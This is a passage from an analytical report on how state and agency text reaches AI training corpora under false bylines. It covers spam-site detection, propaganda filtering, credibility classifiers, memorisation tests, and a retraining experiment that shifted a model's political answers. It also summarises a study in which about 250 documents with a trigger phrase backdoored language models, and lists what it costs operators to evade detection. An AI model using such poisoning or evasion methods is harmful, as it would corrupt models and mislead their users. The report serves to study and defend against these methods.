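| Containment of A in the copy | 1, even on a longer page | 0 | 0.71 for the sentence alone |
| Embedding-based matching | Finds it | Probably finds it, along with honest reports of the same advice | Finds it but may not register the changed interval |
| Dates, archives and links | Can support the agency's priority if an archive saved its page early | Same, but a common source is harder to rule out | Same, and "two weeks" helps to identify later copies of D |
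| Authorship attribution | May point to the agency's drafter if she is among the candidates | May point to the rewriter or to a language model | Same as B |
| Authorship verification | Can show that the doctor's articles don't match one another | Can suggest that one writer used several reporters' names | Little use, because the page names an agency, not a writer |
| Detector of machine-written text | Judges how the agency drafted the notice | May reveal automated rewriting | Same as B |

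## Detecting spam sites and invented reporters

Version B's wording isn't suspicious, but the health-tips site that published it might be. The fictitious doctor may have published 40 articles in one day, on subjects from gout to mortgages, and the site may share a server with 60 others that look just like it. Such evidence can discredit a byline even if nobody finds the agency's notice. It also saves work, because an investigator can judge a site once instead of checking every page.

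Most of this evidence is outside the text of a page, so a text-only corpus lacks it. For example, two sites probably have the same owner if their HTML contains the same analytics code, an account number that lets the owner count visitors. Text extraction removes this code.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it costs to avoid | Does it survive in a text-only corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared servers, registration dates and page templates | Sites that one operator set up together | Little money, but some planning | No |
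| Shared analytics codes | Sites with one owner | Almost nothing, since each site can have its own account | No |
| Publication volume | Automated sites and aggregators | Publishing less, which may defeat the site's purpose | Partly, if the corpus keeps addresses and dates |
| Link patterns | Sites that only link to one another | Time or money to get links from respected sites | No, though addresses allow a match with separate link data |
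| Share of copied pages | Reposting sites | Very little with a language model to reword the text | Yes, until deduplication |
| Author's history and portrait | Reporters who left no trace elsewhere | Some work on fake profiles | The name may survive, but the portrait does not |
| Impossible output | One name on more articles than a person could write | Nothing, since an operator can invent more names | Only if extraction keeps bylines |
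| Leftover prompts and chatbot phrases | Careless machine rewriting | A quick search before publishing | Yes |

### Servers, registrations and names

Hosting records are useful because they exist before a site publishes anything. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained a classifier on 33 features of a site's domain name, registration, security certificate and hosting. They used about 550 each of disinformation sites, authentic news sites and other sites. Disinformation sites more often got their domain names from cheap registrars, while real news sites tended to have older registrations. Analytics codes didn't improve the classifier.

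On this collection, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen disinformation site as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other site about 95 percent of the time. Hounsel and colleagues then ran it for five days on 1,326,151 live websites. They checked 100 of the sites it had labelled as disinformation and found that only about five were disinformation sites.

They still thought this was good enough for practical use, because a person can dismiss a false alarm quickly, and the trial found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. But a corpus builder who deleted every flagged site would lose 19 other sites for every disinformation site removed. Part of the drop came from disinformation being rare on the live web. The classifier may also have learned to recognise dead websites, since only about a third of the disinformation sites in its training data were still online, compared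 with all of the news sites.

Operators have also learned to hide these traces. DomainTools, a company that tracks domain registrations, studied 48 domains of a Russian network that imitates Western newspapers. Its *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that the operators registered the domains through at least five registrars and hid many of their servers behind Cloudflare, a service that relays web traffic. The domains pointed to 34 different IP addresses, so grouping them by address would have produced only small clusters.

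The fake sites were easier to identify by their registration dates and domain names. The registrations came in two bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024. Many names followed a template, such as a newspaper's name with a doubled letter ("bildd" for *Bild*) or an unusual domain ending. When the operators lost rrn.media, they moved to rrn.so. An operator can easily stagger registration dates, but still needs a name resembling *Der Spiegel* to impersonate it.

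### Volume and copying

High output is only weak evidence that a site is spam. The Pravda network's estimated output averages about 50 articles a day per site that VIGINUM listed, which a busy newspaper website that runs wire stories could match.

The share of a site's pages that are copied is more relevant to laundering, but it doesn't separate scrapers from honest local newspapers. A rule against mostly copied text would have flagged many American local papers of the 1950s, which relied on wire services.

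A builder would also have to calculate a site's share of copied pages before removing duplicates, and save it. Suppose the health-tips site copied 950 of its 1,000 pages. Deduplication keeps one copy of each page at random, so it may delete most of the site's 950. The remaining pages would then have no duplicates in the corpus, and the site would look original.

### Does the reporter exist?

Checking a byline by hand is fairly simple. An investigator looks for the reporter's earlier work, an employer or colleagues who mention her, and uses of her portrait under other names. The odd Facebook account behind the byline of HaiEnergy's Julian Sonntag was a strong hint that he was invented. A machine-generated portrait is another such hint, though real people who prefer not to show their faces might also use one.

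A missing history does not prove that a reporter is fictional, since a 22-year-old in her first job has none and an exiled journalist may write under a pseudonym to protect relatives at home. A convincing history is also weak evidence that a byline is genuine, because an operator can use a real person's name, as *People's Daily* apparently did with LeBron James.

Software can more easily check how much each reporter publishes. If a corpus keeps bylines and dates, a program can list every name with more than, say, 30 articles on one day. Somebody would have to remove "Staff" and the names of news agencies from the list. This check would probably miss CopyCop, which has invented so many reporters that each could have a believable workload. Grouping the names by writing style might help there.

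Leftover machine text is the signal most likely to reach a corpus intact. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* describes an early search from April 2023, when analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. They found 49 sites that appeared to be mostly or entirely machine-written. Anyone can run the same search on a corpus, although it will also find articles about chatbots.

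Operators can easily delete such phrases, and NewsGuard no longer depends on them. In March, NewsGuard (2026) announced a service that uses detection software from Pangram Labs. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that human analysts then remove false positives, and that the total is 3,006 sites, with 300 to 500 more each month. Some of the growth since 2023 must come from the better method. A site counts if machines wrote a significant share of its content, it doesn't disclose this, and its layout is misleading. So a site that copied ministries' notices word for word under invented names would not qualify.

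### What search engines prohibit

Google has the most detailed public rules on copied and mass-produced pages. It added three of them in March 2024, according to *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). One covers scaled content abuse, which means making large numbers of unoriginal pages to manipulate search rankings. The other two cover reusing expired domains for the same purpose and abusing an established site's reputation.

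Google's current spam policies also prohibit scraping, which includes republishing other sites' content without adding anything "or even citing the original source". Version B fits that description well, and Version C might count as a copy with slight modifications. The rule on scaled content mentions automated translation, so it would cover a site that mass-produced pages like the Spanish version of the notice. But these rules apply to pages that exist to manipulate rankings, so a retired teacher who pastes the notice into her blog doesn't break them.

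The site reputation policy seems closer to the KLAS-TV case, because it covers outside material that a site publishes mainly to exploit its good standing in search results. Google's reviewers may consider whether anything contradicts a page's stated authorship and whether the same text appears on many other sites. However, the policy exempts wire services, press-release services and news that one publication syndicates from another, so it probably wouldn't apply to a *Global Times* article that arrived through PR Newswire.

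Google may rank pages that break its rules lower or remove them from the results. In the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), it applies no such penalty under the site reputation policy, but may rank third-party material separately from the rest of the site. The policies give no removal figures, and there seems to be no public count of the scraped pages Google has removed. The clearest available figure is the total for the Chinese public relations networks, more than 1,000 blocked sites.

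### What corpus builders filter

Corpus builders mostly filter out pornography, spam and bad prose. An address blocklist can also remove a well-written propaganda site if someone has listed it. But entries can go out of date. According to DomainTools, by 2026 unknown people had taken over rrn.world, one of the Russian network's old domains, and were using it to expose the group behind the network. A list that still bans the address would now remove the pages exposing the group. Since a corpus such as FineWeb contains pages from many years, its builders would ideally block a domain only for the years when the offending owner had it.

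*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious published attempt to filter state propaganda out of training data. Tilde, a Latvian company, trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 34 European languages, using existing web collections including FineWeb2. For every language, it blocked domains on public and custom lists of disinformation sites. It also blocked the Pravda network and Russian outlets whose distribution the EU has banned since March 2022.

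The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda, so the developers used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters. They deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which held about 5 percent of the Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian pages on these subjects disproportionately give the state's view because the law suppresses other views. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can lead to 15 years in prison.

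Laundering can't defeat the topic filter, because the filter ignores the source. It removes a defence ministry's statement about the war even when the statement appears under an invented blogger's name. But it also removes an exiled reporter's article against the war, and it keeps a laundered notice about pensions. The filter covers only Russian, so a Finnish translation of the ministry's statement would pass unless its address was on a blocklist.

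Bergmanis and colleagues report no error rate, so it is unclear how many of the deleted documents were propaganda. They say meaningful ablations, which would mean training a second model without the filter and comparing the two, would have taken too much computing. They also did no formal bias evaluation, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Reading a few hundred of the deleted documents would have taken far fewer resources than an ablation and given at least a rough error rate.

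Two of TildeOpen's ordinary cleaning rules also affect official text. One deletes documents of fewer than 50 words, which would remove the agency's 21-word notice if the page contained nothing else. The other replaces email addresses and phone numbers with made-up ones to protect privacy, so a press release could keep its wording but end up with a false contact address.

### Judging unfamiliar sites

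Blocklists can't cover sites that nobody has reviewed, so researchers have trained classifiers to estimate reliability. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, fine-tuned a small language model to score text from 0.1 to 1.0. They tested it on more than 1,100 statements from sources that were not in its training data. Its average error was 0.09, and it explained 78 percent of the variation in scores. When they sorted the scores into low, middle and high, they reported 84 percent accuracy, and the model never mistook low for high. (Their breakdown by group implies at least 85 percent.)

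These results are less impressive than they look because Chandra and colleagues made the unreliable statements by damaging the originals, most of which came from reliable sources. They swapped words for their opposites, altered numbers, shuffled passages or inserted nonsense, and lowered the score to match. For example, a statement from a source rated 0.9 would get 0.45 after its numbers were changed. A model can do well on this test by detecting damaged text, but laundered text usually isn't damaged. Even version D, which has an altered number, reads as smoothly as the original. TRACE also ignores author credentials, so it has no basis for scoring version A higher than version B.

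*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) provides better evidence about new sites. Its system never receives the site's name. Language models check each article for factual errors, propaganda, bias and a misleading title, using Google results for the factual check. The system gives recent articles more weight, and a decision tree then rates the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

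The researchers tested the system on 60 sites. Half launched after the release of the language model it uses, and the other half were represented only by articles published after that date. The system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating for 92 percent of the sites, compared with 56 percent for GPT-5.5 relying only on its training. With only 60 sites, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 82 to 96 percent. It also needs several articles per site. In a separate test, it rated Fox News as highly credible based on one neutral article, but it made no mistakes on sites with eight or more articles.

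The system's ratings were poorly suited to detecting laundered text because they depended mostly on the share of articles that were factual and the share that were free of propaganda. If the health-tips site filled its pages with accurate health agency notices, all under the names of fictitious doctors, it would probably get the top rating.

Link patterns might expose such a site, and Common Crawl's data makes it possible to study them on a large scale. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built monthly maps of at least 45 million domains and about a billion links. Its best classifier, which combined links with page text over three months, was 85 percent accurate, but most of its labels came from lists of phishing sites, which steal passwords and are a very different target. A version trained only on misinformation labels and tested on everything scored 47 percent, less than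 giving every site the same label would have scored.

Links also change quickly. A classifier that used only links from November 2024 was 74 percent accurate on that month and 54 percent accurate on December. The accuracy of one that also used text fell only from 82 to 79 percent. On a separate set of 11,520 news sites with expert ratings between 0 and 1, the best model's average error was 0.107, compared with 0.167 for always guessing the average rating. The model is accurate enough to be useful for ranking sites, but not to justify deleting one.

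*Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of link, connecting news sites that people share in the same Telegram chats. Unreliable sites tend to appear together. The best model sorted sites into three classes with 63 percent accuracy when article text was included and 53 percent when it wasn't, compared with 36 percent for random guessing. It recognised 101 of 171 unreliable sites.

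A builder could instead ask a language model about each site. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the sites it considers unreliable. But among the sites NewsGuard considers reliable, the models labelled right-leaning ones unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Filtering a corpus this way could remove honest conservative newspapers, and GPT-5.5's 56 percent suggests that the approach would also work badly for new sites.

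### A calculation of false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when its target is rare. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 1 percent of pages are laundered, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. The share of flagged pages that are laundered is then:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

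Of 100,000 pages, 1,000 are laundered, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 4,950 of the other 99,000, so only about 15 percent of the 5,850 flagged pages are laundered. For half of the flagged pages to be laundered, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

Whether 15 percent precision is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. It is far too low to justify publicly accusing anyone. A corpus builder might accept it, because deleting all the flagged pages would cut the laundered share from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent while removing 5 percent of the honest pages. Builders routinely discard far more than that for weaker reasons. But this reasoning assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over the web, which is almost certainly untrue.

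### Useful pages with the wrong name

A spam filter is designed to find worthless pages, but laundered official text is often worth reading. Version B gives sound medical advice in clear prose. The *Global Times* article on KLAS-TV's site had a professional newsroom behind it and a reputable web address. Making a spam filter better at recognising junk would not help it find either page.

Corpus builders can remove laundered text without recognising it by blocking the sites that publish it. Blocking the health-tips site for any reason also removes version B and its fictitious doctor. This works well for networks of fake newspapers, which contain little worth keeping. It doesn't work for KLAS-TV, because a builder would have to discard the television station's local reporting to remove a few articles.

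The order of the steps also matters. If a builder blocks the site before removing duplicates, only the agency's page and version D remain, so the agency's page has a one in two chance of being kept instead of one in three. If the builder removes duplicates first and happens to keep version B, blocking the site afterwards deletes the last copy of the notice's wording.

The stronger objection is that honest publishers can look like spammers. A laid-off reporter might start a small-town news site on a cheap new domain, fill most of it with wire stories, and write the rest herself. Her site would score badly on registration date, hosting and copied text, and perhaps on output per author. An exile newspaper whose writers use pseudonyms would score no better.

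Removing syndicated copies may remove some stories from the corpus entirely. Many reputable news sites block AI crawlers, so a licensed copy on a small site may be the only version a crawler can get. A corpus builder could keep such pages and delete only the doubtful bylines. For version B, that would remove the misattribution but leave the laundered text in the corpus.

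## Official text found in training corpora and its effect on answers

Official wording is common in the Chinese part of at least one large training corpus, and further training on such text makes a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. It is harder to show that official wording in training data explains how commercial chatbots answer, because their developers keep that data secret. Waight and colleagues addressed this problem in six studies, published together in *Nature* in May 2026, none of which counted true or false bylines.

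### State wording in a Chinese corpus

For the first study, the researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus of cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl text. About 3.1 million of its 189.5 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared enough five-word sequences with a scripted newspaper article or an article from Xuexi Qiangguo to count as a match.

Documents about politics matched much more often, at rates from 3.3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword, with the highest rate for those that mentioned a plenum of the Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The researchers found additional matches when they compared a sample of the corpus with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and with transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news, so 1.64 percent is a low estimate for state media as a whole.

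Waight and colleagues report that the matching documents are about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares copies of state text on any site with Wikipedia articles on Wikipedia's own site. For a fairer comparison in their supplement, they searched the corpus for the wording of 745,640 Wikipedia articles by the same method and matched 0.13 percent of documents. By that measure, state-coordinated text is still about 12 times as common.

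Most matching documents share some passages with the state text rather than reposting it, and many combine several items with no single subject. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged whether one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. One found copying in 86 percent of the pairs and the other in 95 percent. Waight and colleagues suspect that standard official phrases, which have spread across the Chinese internet, account for more of the matches than sites carrying whole scripts do. A hospital's report on its own Party meeting could match because of such phrases, even with an accurate byline.

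Only 12 percent of matches came from known government or news sites. The researchers recognised these sites by "gov.cn" in the address or by a 2019 list of 3,383 Chinese news sites, and they say the true share is probably higher. Known sites supplied 7.6 percent of all the Chinese documents. Combined with the overall match rate, these figures imply that about 2.6 percent of documents from known sites matched, compared with about 1.6 percent of documents from everywhere else.

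State wording has spread widely, but the matching pages on other sites may not carry false bylines, and some probably only repeat a common slogan. To estimate how many bylines are false, researchers would have to take a random sample of the 3.1 million documents, find the original web pages, and check whether the named people wrote them. They would need the original pages because text extraction may have removed the bylines. A few hundred pages would be enough for a rough estimate.

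The search also missed most other official text, because documents such as a town's notice about its water supply don't resemble a scripted news article. Documents from Chinese government and court domains make up 1.65 percent of the Chinese corpus. The similarity to 1.64 percent is a coincidence, because the two groups seem to overlap very little.

### State media counted by publisher

Li and colleagues searched by web domain instead, and released the 118 million pages they found in FineWeb and FineWeb2 as a dataset called WorldStateMedia. It covers 136 countries and includes government-funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC.

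In English, state media of both kinds is a small part of the corpus. It made up 0.36 percent of pages in 2013, about 0.6 percent in early 2017 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Other languages vary enormously:

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
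| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Chinese comes last because the rest of the Chinese web is so large. FineWeb2 has 166,000 pages in Uyghur, so about 30,000 pages from state outlets make up 17.8 percent. A model that learns Uyghur from this corpus has little other Uyghur text to learn from. The Nynorsk text depends on state-funded media nearly as much as the Belarusian text does, but the Nynorsk outlets are all editorially independent.

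Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to two changes: controlled outlets' pages more than doubled in 2016, and independent outlets' pages fell several-fold in 2024, which they think happened because publishers blocked crawlers. The percentages are based on 2025 labels, applied to every year. US government broadcasters, including Voice of America, changed from independent to controlled in the 2025 labels, so even their 2013 pages count as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

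The English part of the dataset has 79 million pages but only 21 million different addresses, because FineWeb keeps duplicates from different snapshots. Each address appears nearly four times on average. The other languages, which come from FineWeb2, have 39 million pages and 37 million addresses.

A cruder measure is whether a site appears in a crawl at all. A search of Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media sites found 325 of them. A site counts as found if the crawler saved even one page, so the result shows that hardly any of these sites kept the crawler out, but not how much text it collected.

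### What an archive holds and what it misses

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the Pravda network's English site had 37 articles in the whole Common Crawl archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes crawling easy by providing a sitemap, a list of its pages for crawlers to follow.

DFRLab is much too confident when it writes that so much propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly crawl of 2.2 billion pages, they would make up less than 0.002 percent of it, and developers may filter them out. They could matter more for a narrow subject, such as a false story that hardly any other site covers. DFRLab couldn't test this, because it used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, and most of the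 pages are newer than that.

Common Crawl has saved many pages from the GLASSBRIDGE group of sites, but because of how the sites are built, it seems to have missed their political articles. The text of these articles appears only after a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. DFRLab checked several saved pages and found no article text. The press releases that the firms used as commercial padding on the same sites loaded without a script, so the crawler saved them in full.

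This was probably an accident, and the firms could fix it in an afternoon by choosing another template. But it means a count of archived addresses can greatly overstate how much of a network's text a model could learn from.

### Phrases that models can finish

If a model can complete a passage that it would be unlikely to guess, its developers probably trained it on that passage or a copy. For their second study, Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each and compared the models' continuations with the real endings, using a normalised edit distance:

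$$d(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

The edits are the characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn continuation a into ending b, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts. Identical texts have a distance of 0. The researchers counted a phrase as memorised if the distance was below 0.4, which allows quite a few differences.

The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. About half of the memorised state phrases still qualified under a stricter limit of 0.2. The state phrases were not simply easier to guess. In a sample of the corpus, 6.5 percent of their openings had only one possible ending, compared with 44 percent of the ordinary openings.

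Some of the ordinary phrases that models completed were notices about reprinting. In one, the news portal Sina says that it carries an article to spread information and doesn't necessarily endorse it. Another requires sites that copy an article to keep its source note. So models have memorised some of the Chinese web's boilerplate about sources, but the test doesn't show that they can connect a notice with the article it accompanied.

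Many of the state phrases were strings of Party slogans that appear on thousands of pages, so completing one is weak evidence that a model trained on any particular article. Waight and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with 6,499 three-sentence passages, each from an article that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models completed 37 different passages between them, or about 0.6 percent. Claude Opus completed 26 and Claude Sonnet completed one.

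Even these passages include formulaic text, such as messages of condolence and announcements of presidential decrees. One announcement lists new laws in nearly identical sentences. GPT-4's continuation put a data security law where the real text has a law on deed tax, but the test counted it as memorised because nearly everything else matched. The continuation has the same fault as version D of the invented notice. The test is still good evidence that the models trained on official text or close copies of it, because other completions were long and almost exact. It can't show which copies the models trained on or whose names were on them.

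DFRLab used a similar method on Llama 3.1 405B. It gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article in which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023.

Llama also reproduced a press release from China's state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. DFRLab presents the text as GLASSBRIDGE material because sites in that group carry such releases. But DFRLab's illustration of the release comes from PR Newswire, so Llama could just as well have learned the text there.

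When DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in the Russian network that DomainTools studied, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab concludes that a page's presence in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model trained on it. That is true, but the test is weak evidence for it, because models can recite only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters. At that rate, a test of 50 pages would find nothing about 60 percent of the time, even if the model had trained on all of them. Llama 3.1 405B is much larger and should recite more, but DFRLab doesn't report how many pages it tried.

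Reciting a text is also different from repeating its claims in an answer. DFRLab tested a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to answer questions. A model that can complete RT's article from its first sentence might still generate an answer calling the story about the laboratories false. Its training data may include many articles debunking the story, some of which quote RT at length.

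### Changing the training text

To find out whether state text changes answers, Waight and colleagues needed a model whose training they could control. They chose Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies of it further training on three collections:

- scripted newspaper articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
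- ordinary Chinese documents from CulturaX, without any that resembled state-coordinated media, matched by length

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They then trained every copy on the same English questions and answers so that it could hold a conversation, and asked it 144 political questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a copy without the Chinese training and picked the answer more favourable to China.

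After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. An answer counted as more favourable even if it was only slightly less critical of China, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model praised China. When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, scripted articles again had the largest effect.

Training on either of the two comparison collections also shifted answers in China's favour, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The rest seems to come from something specific to the scripts. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted newspaper articles answered no but described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripts called China a democracy.

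Individual answers don't always follow this order. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on ordinary web text said that they are and that China has a multi-party electoral system. This answer is both flattering and wrong, and a model can evidently give such an answer without learning it from a script.

The topic matching was also loose. One category was "business and finance", so the scripts may have contained more about leaders and institutions than the unscripted articles. The model also saw the Chinese articles late in training, when new text tends to have more influence. Translating the question-and-answer examples into Chinese reduced the effect, which suggests that ordinary later training can partly offset it. The main result still held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

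The experiment's biggest gap on laundering is that it changed the text but never its attribution. Nobody trained one copy of the model on scripts that named Xinhua and another on the same scripts under invented reporters' names. The scripts shifted the model's answers, but the experiment can't show whether hiding their origin would have changed the size of the shift.

The effect spread to other languages. After simplified Chinese, it was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. English answers also changed, though less than Chinese ones.

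### Why 250 documents is the wrong number

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested documents that contained a rare trigger phrase followed by random text. About 250 of them were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. DFRLab cites this result to support its warning, but describes it much more broadly than the experiment supports, as showing that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of large models.

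This result about hidden triggers is worrying, but it can't be applied directly to beliefs. The trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted the 250 documents. A false story about Ukraine has to compete with all the other text on the subject in the corpus. A propagandist also wants the model to repeat the story in answer to ordinary questions, not only after a secret phrase. That could take far more documents, and the number probably depends on how much other text there is. A few hundred pages might well be enough for a story that nobody else has covered.

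DFRLab also writes that once harmful content is in a model's weights, the only fix is a full retraining. Waight and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, since 6,400 documents were enough to change a finished model's answers, and a developer could presumably change them back. Removing all trace of a text is much harder, but users mostly care about the answers.

### The same question in two languages

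Only the company that makes a commercial chatbot can retrain it on different data, so in their fourth study Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that state media affects its answers. A model answering in Chinese draws more on Chinese training text. If that text contains a lot of state media, the model's answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

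The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated each answer into the other language, so that the judges couldn't tell which language it was first written in. Nine research assistants picked the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8 percent of the time when it was not. With a language model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. In each company's pair of models, the larger one had the bigger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

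The gap remained when the fifth study repeated the test with 822 prompts that ChatGPT users had written in Chinese about Xi Jinping or the Party, and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a wider sample of users' prompts about Chinese politics, half were requests for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30 percent were requests for information or opinions. A student in China may need official phrasing for an essay, so a favourable answer to such a prompt isn't necessarily a fault.

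People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without the Publicity Department's influence, and this could also explain the results of both studies. In the sixth study, which helps address this possibility, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their official language, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway. They used 4,941 prompts to ask about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language.

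Answers in the local language favoured the government more in countries with less press freedom. Where the press was freest, the Claude models' answers hardly differed between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the local language. National pride alone is unlikely to explain this, because it should also make answers in Norwegian favour Norway. The pattern mostly held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, but it didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in the local languages.

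But press freedom also affects what private media publish. Where criticising the president can lead to prison, private newspapers and bloggers do it less, and a model trained on their text would give more favourable answers about the president even if its corpus contained no state media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that censorship and state publishing work together, and their design can't separate the two effects. Only state publishing can involve laundering, because censored criticism leaves no text to misattribute.

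They also acknowledge that no single study is decisive, that their collection captures only some of the text the Chinese state influences, and that nobody can compare today's commercial models with versions that never saw state media. They argue that one explanation fits all six results better than the alternatives. The argument is reasonable, and strongest for China, where they have the corpus, the memorised passages and the retraining experiment as well as the language gap. For the other 37 countries they have only the language gap.

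A developer's choices can matter more than the language of the question. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99 percent of prompts, in English as well as Chinese.

The team has repeated three of the main studies with newer models. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, newer and larger models complete more of the memorised phrases. All the newer models the team tested were still more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The gap has therefore persisted through two years of model improvements, but the newer tests, like the older ones, cannot easily separate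 the effects of state media from those of censorship.

Waight and colleagues also ran a small study of vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries and concluded that public health agencies can influence models in much the same way. This case is closer to the invented agency's notice than anything in the Chinese material is. The influence is mostly beneficial, since a parent who asks in Icelandic when a child needs a vaccine presumably wants the Icelandic schedule.

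### Live search is a separate route

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the prompt. A false claim can reach users this way on the day somebody publishes it, without having been in the training data. Reports about "LLM grooming", the American Sunlight Project's term for flooding the web with text meant for models, often don't distinguish between claims that reach users through search and claims that reach them through training data.

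The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, which tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of responses. Some prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it, so the figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter Pravda's stories.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the grooming explanation. They tested four chatbots and found that 5 percent of responses repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references came in response to narrow questions on which reliable sites had published little. They call such gaps data voids, and argue that the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches found nothing better, not because the network had manipulated the models.

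The two teams used different prompts and different chatbots, so 33 percent and 5 percent don't directly contradict each other. The lower figure is probably more accurate for ordinary questions. Neither figure is much evidence about training. When a chatbot links to a Pravda page, it has most likely just found the page in a search, which its developer can prevent by blocking the site. Data voids may also be less harmless than the name suggests, since a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many of them, whether or not it intends to.

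In a controlled test of retrieval, Li and colleagues gave four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, together with relevant articles from WorldStateMedia, and checked whether the English answers agreed with Wikipedia about who controls each territory. State media articles lowered agreement in 8 of 16 combinations of model and article selection and raised it in 2. Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, which is unsurprising because the answers were also scored against Wikipedia.

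The answers differed most between languages when each question came with English-language state media articles from the country whose language the question used. Governments write those articles for foreign readers and may argue their case more forcefully in them. Mixing articles from all the countries that claimed a territory made the answers more consistent. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

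Retrieval can help with attribution because the chatbot can link to the page it used. But if that page is version B, the link leads to the health-tips site and its fictitious doctor, and the user still has to work out that the advice came from the agency.

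## Whether models learn which sources to trust

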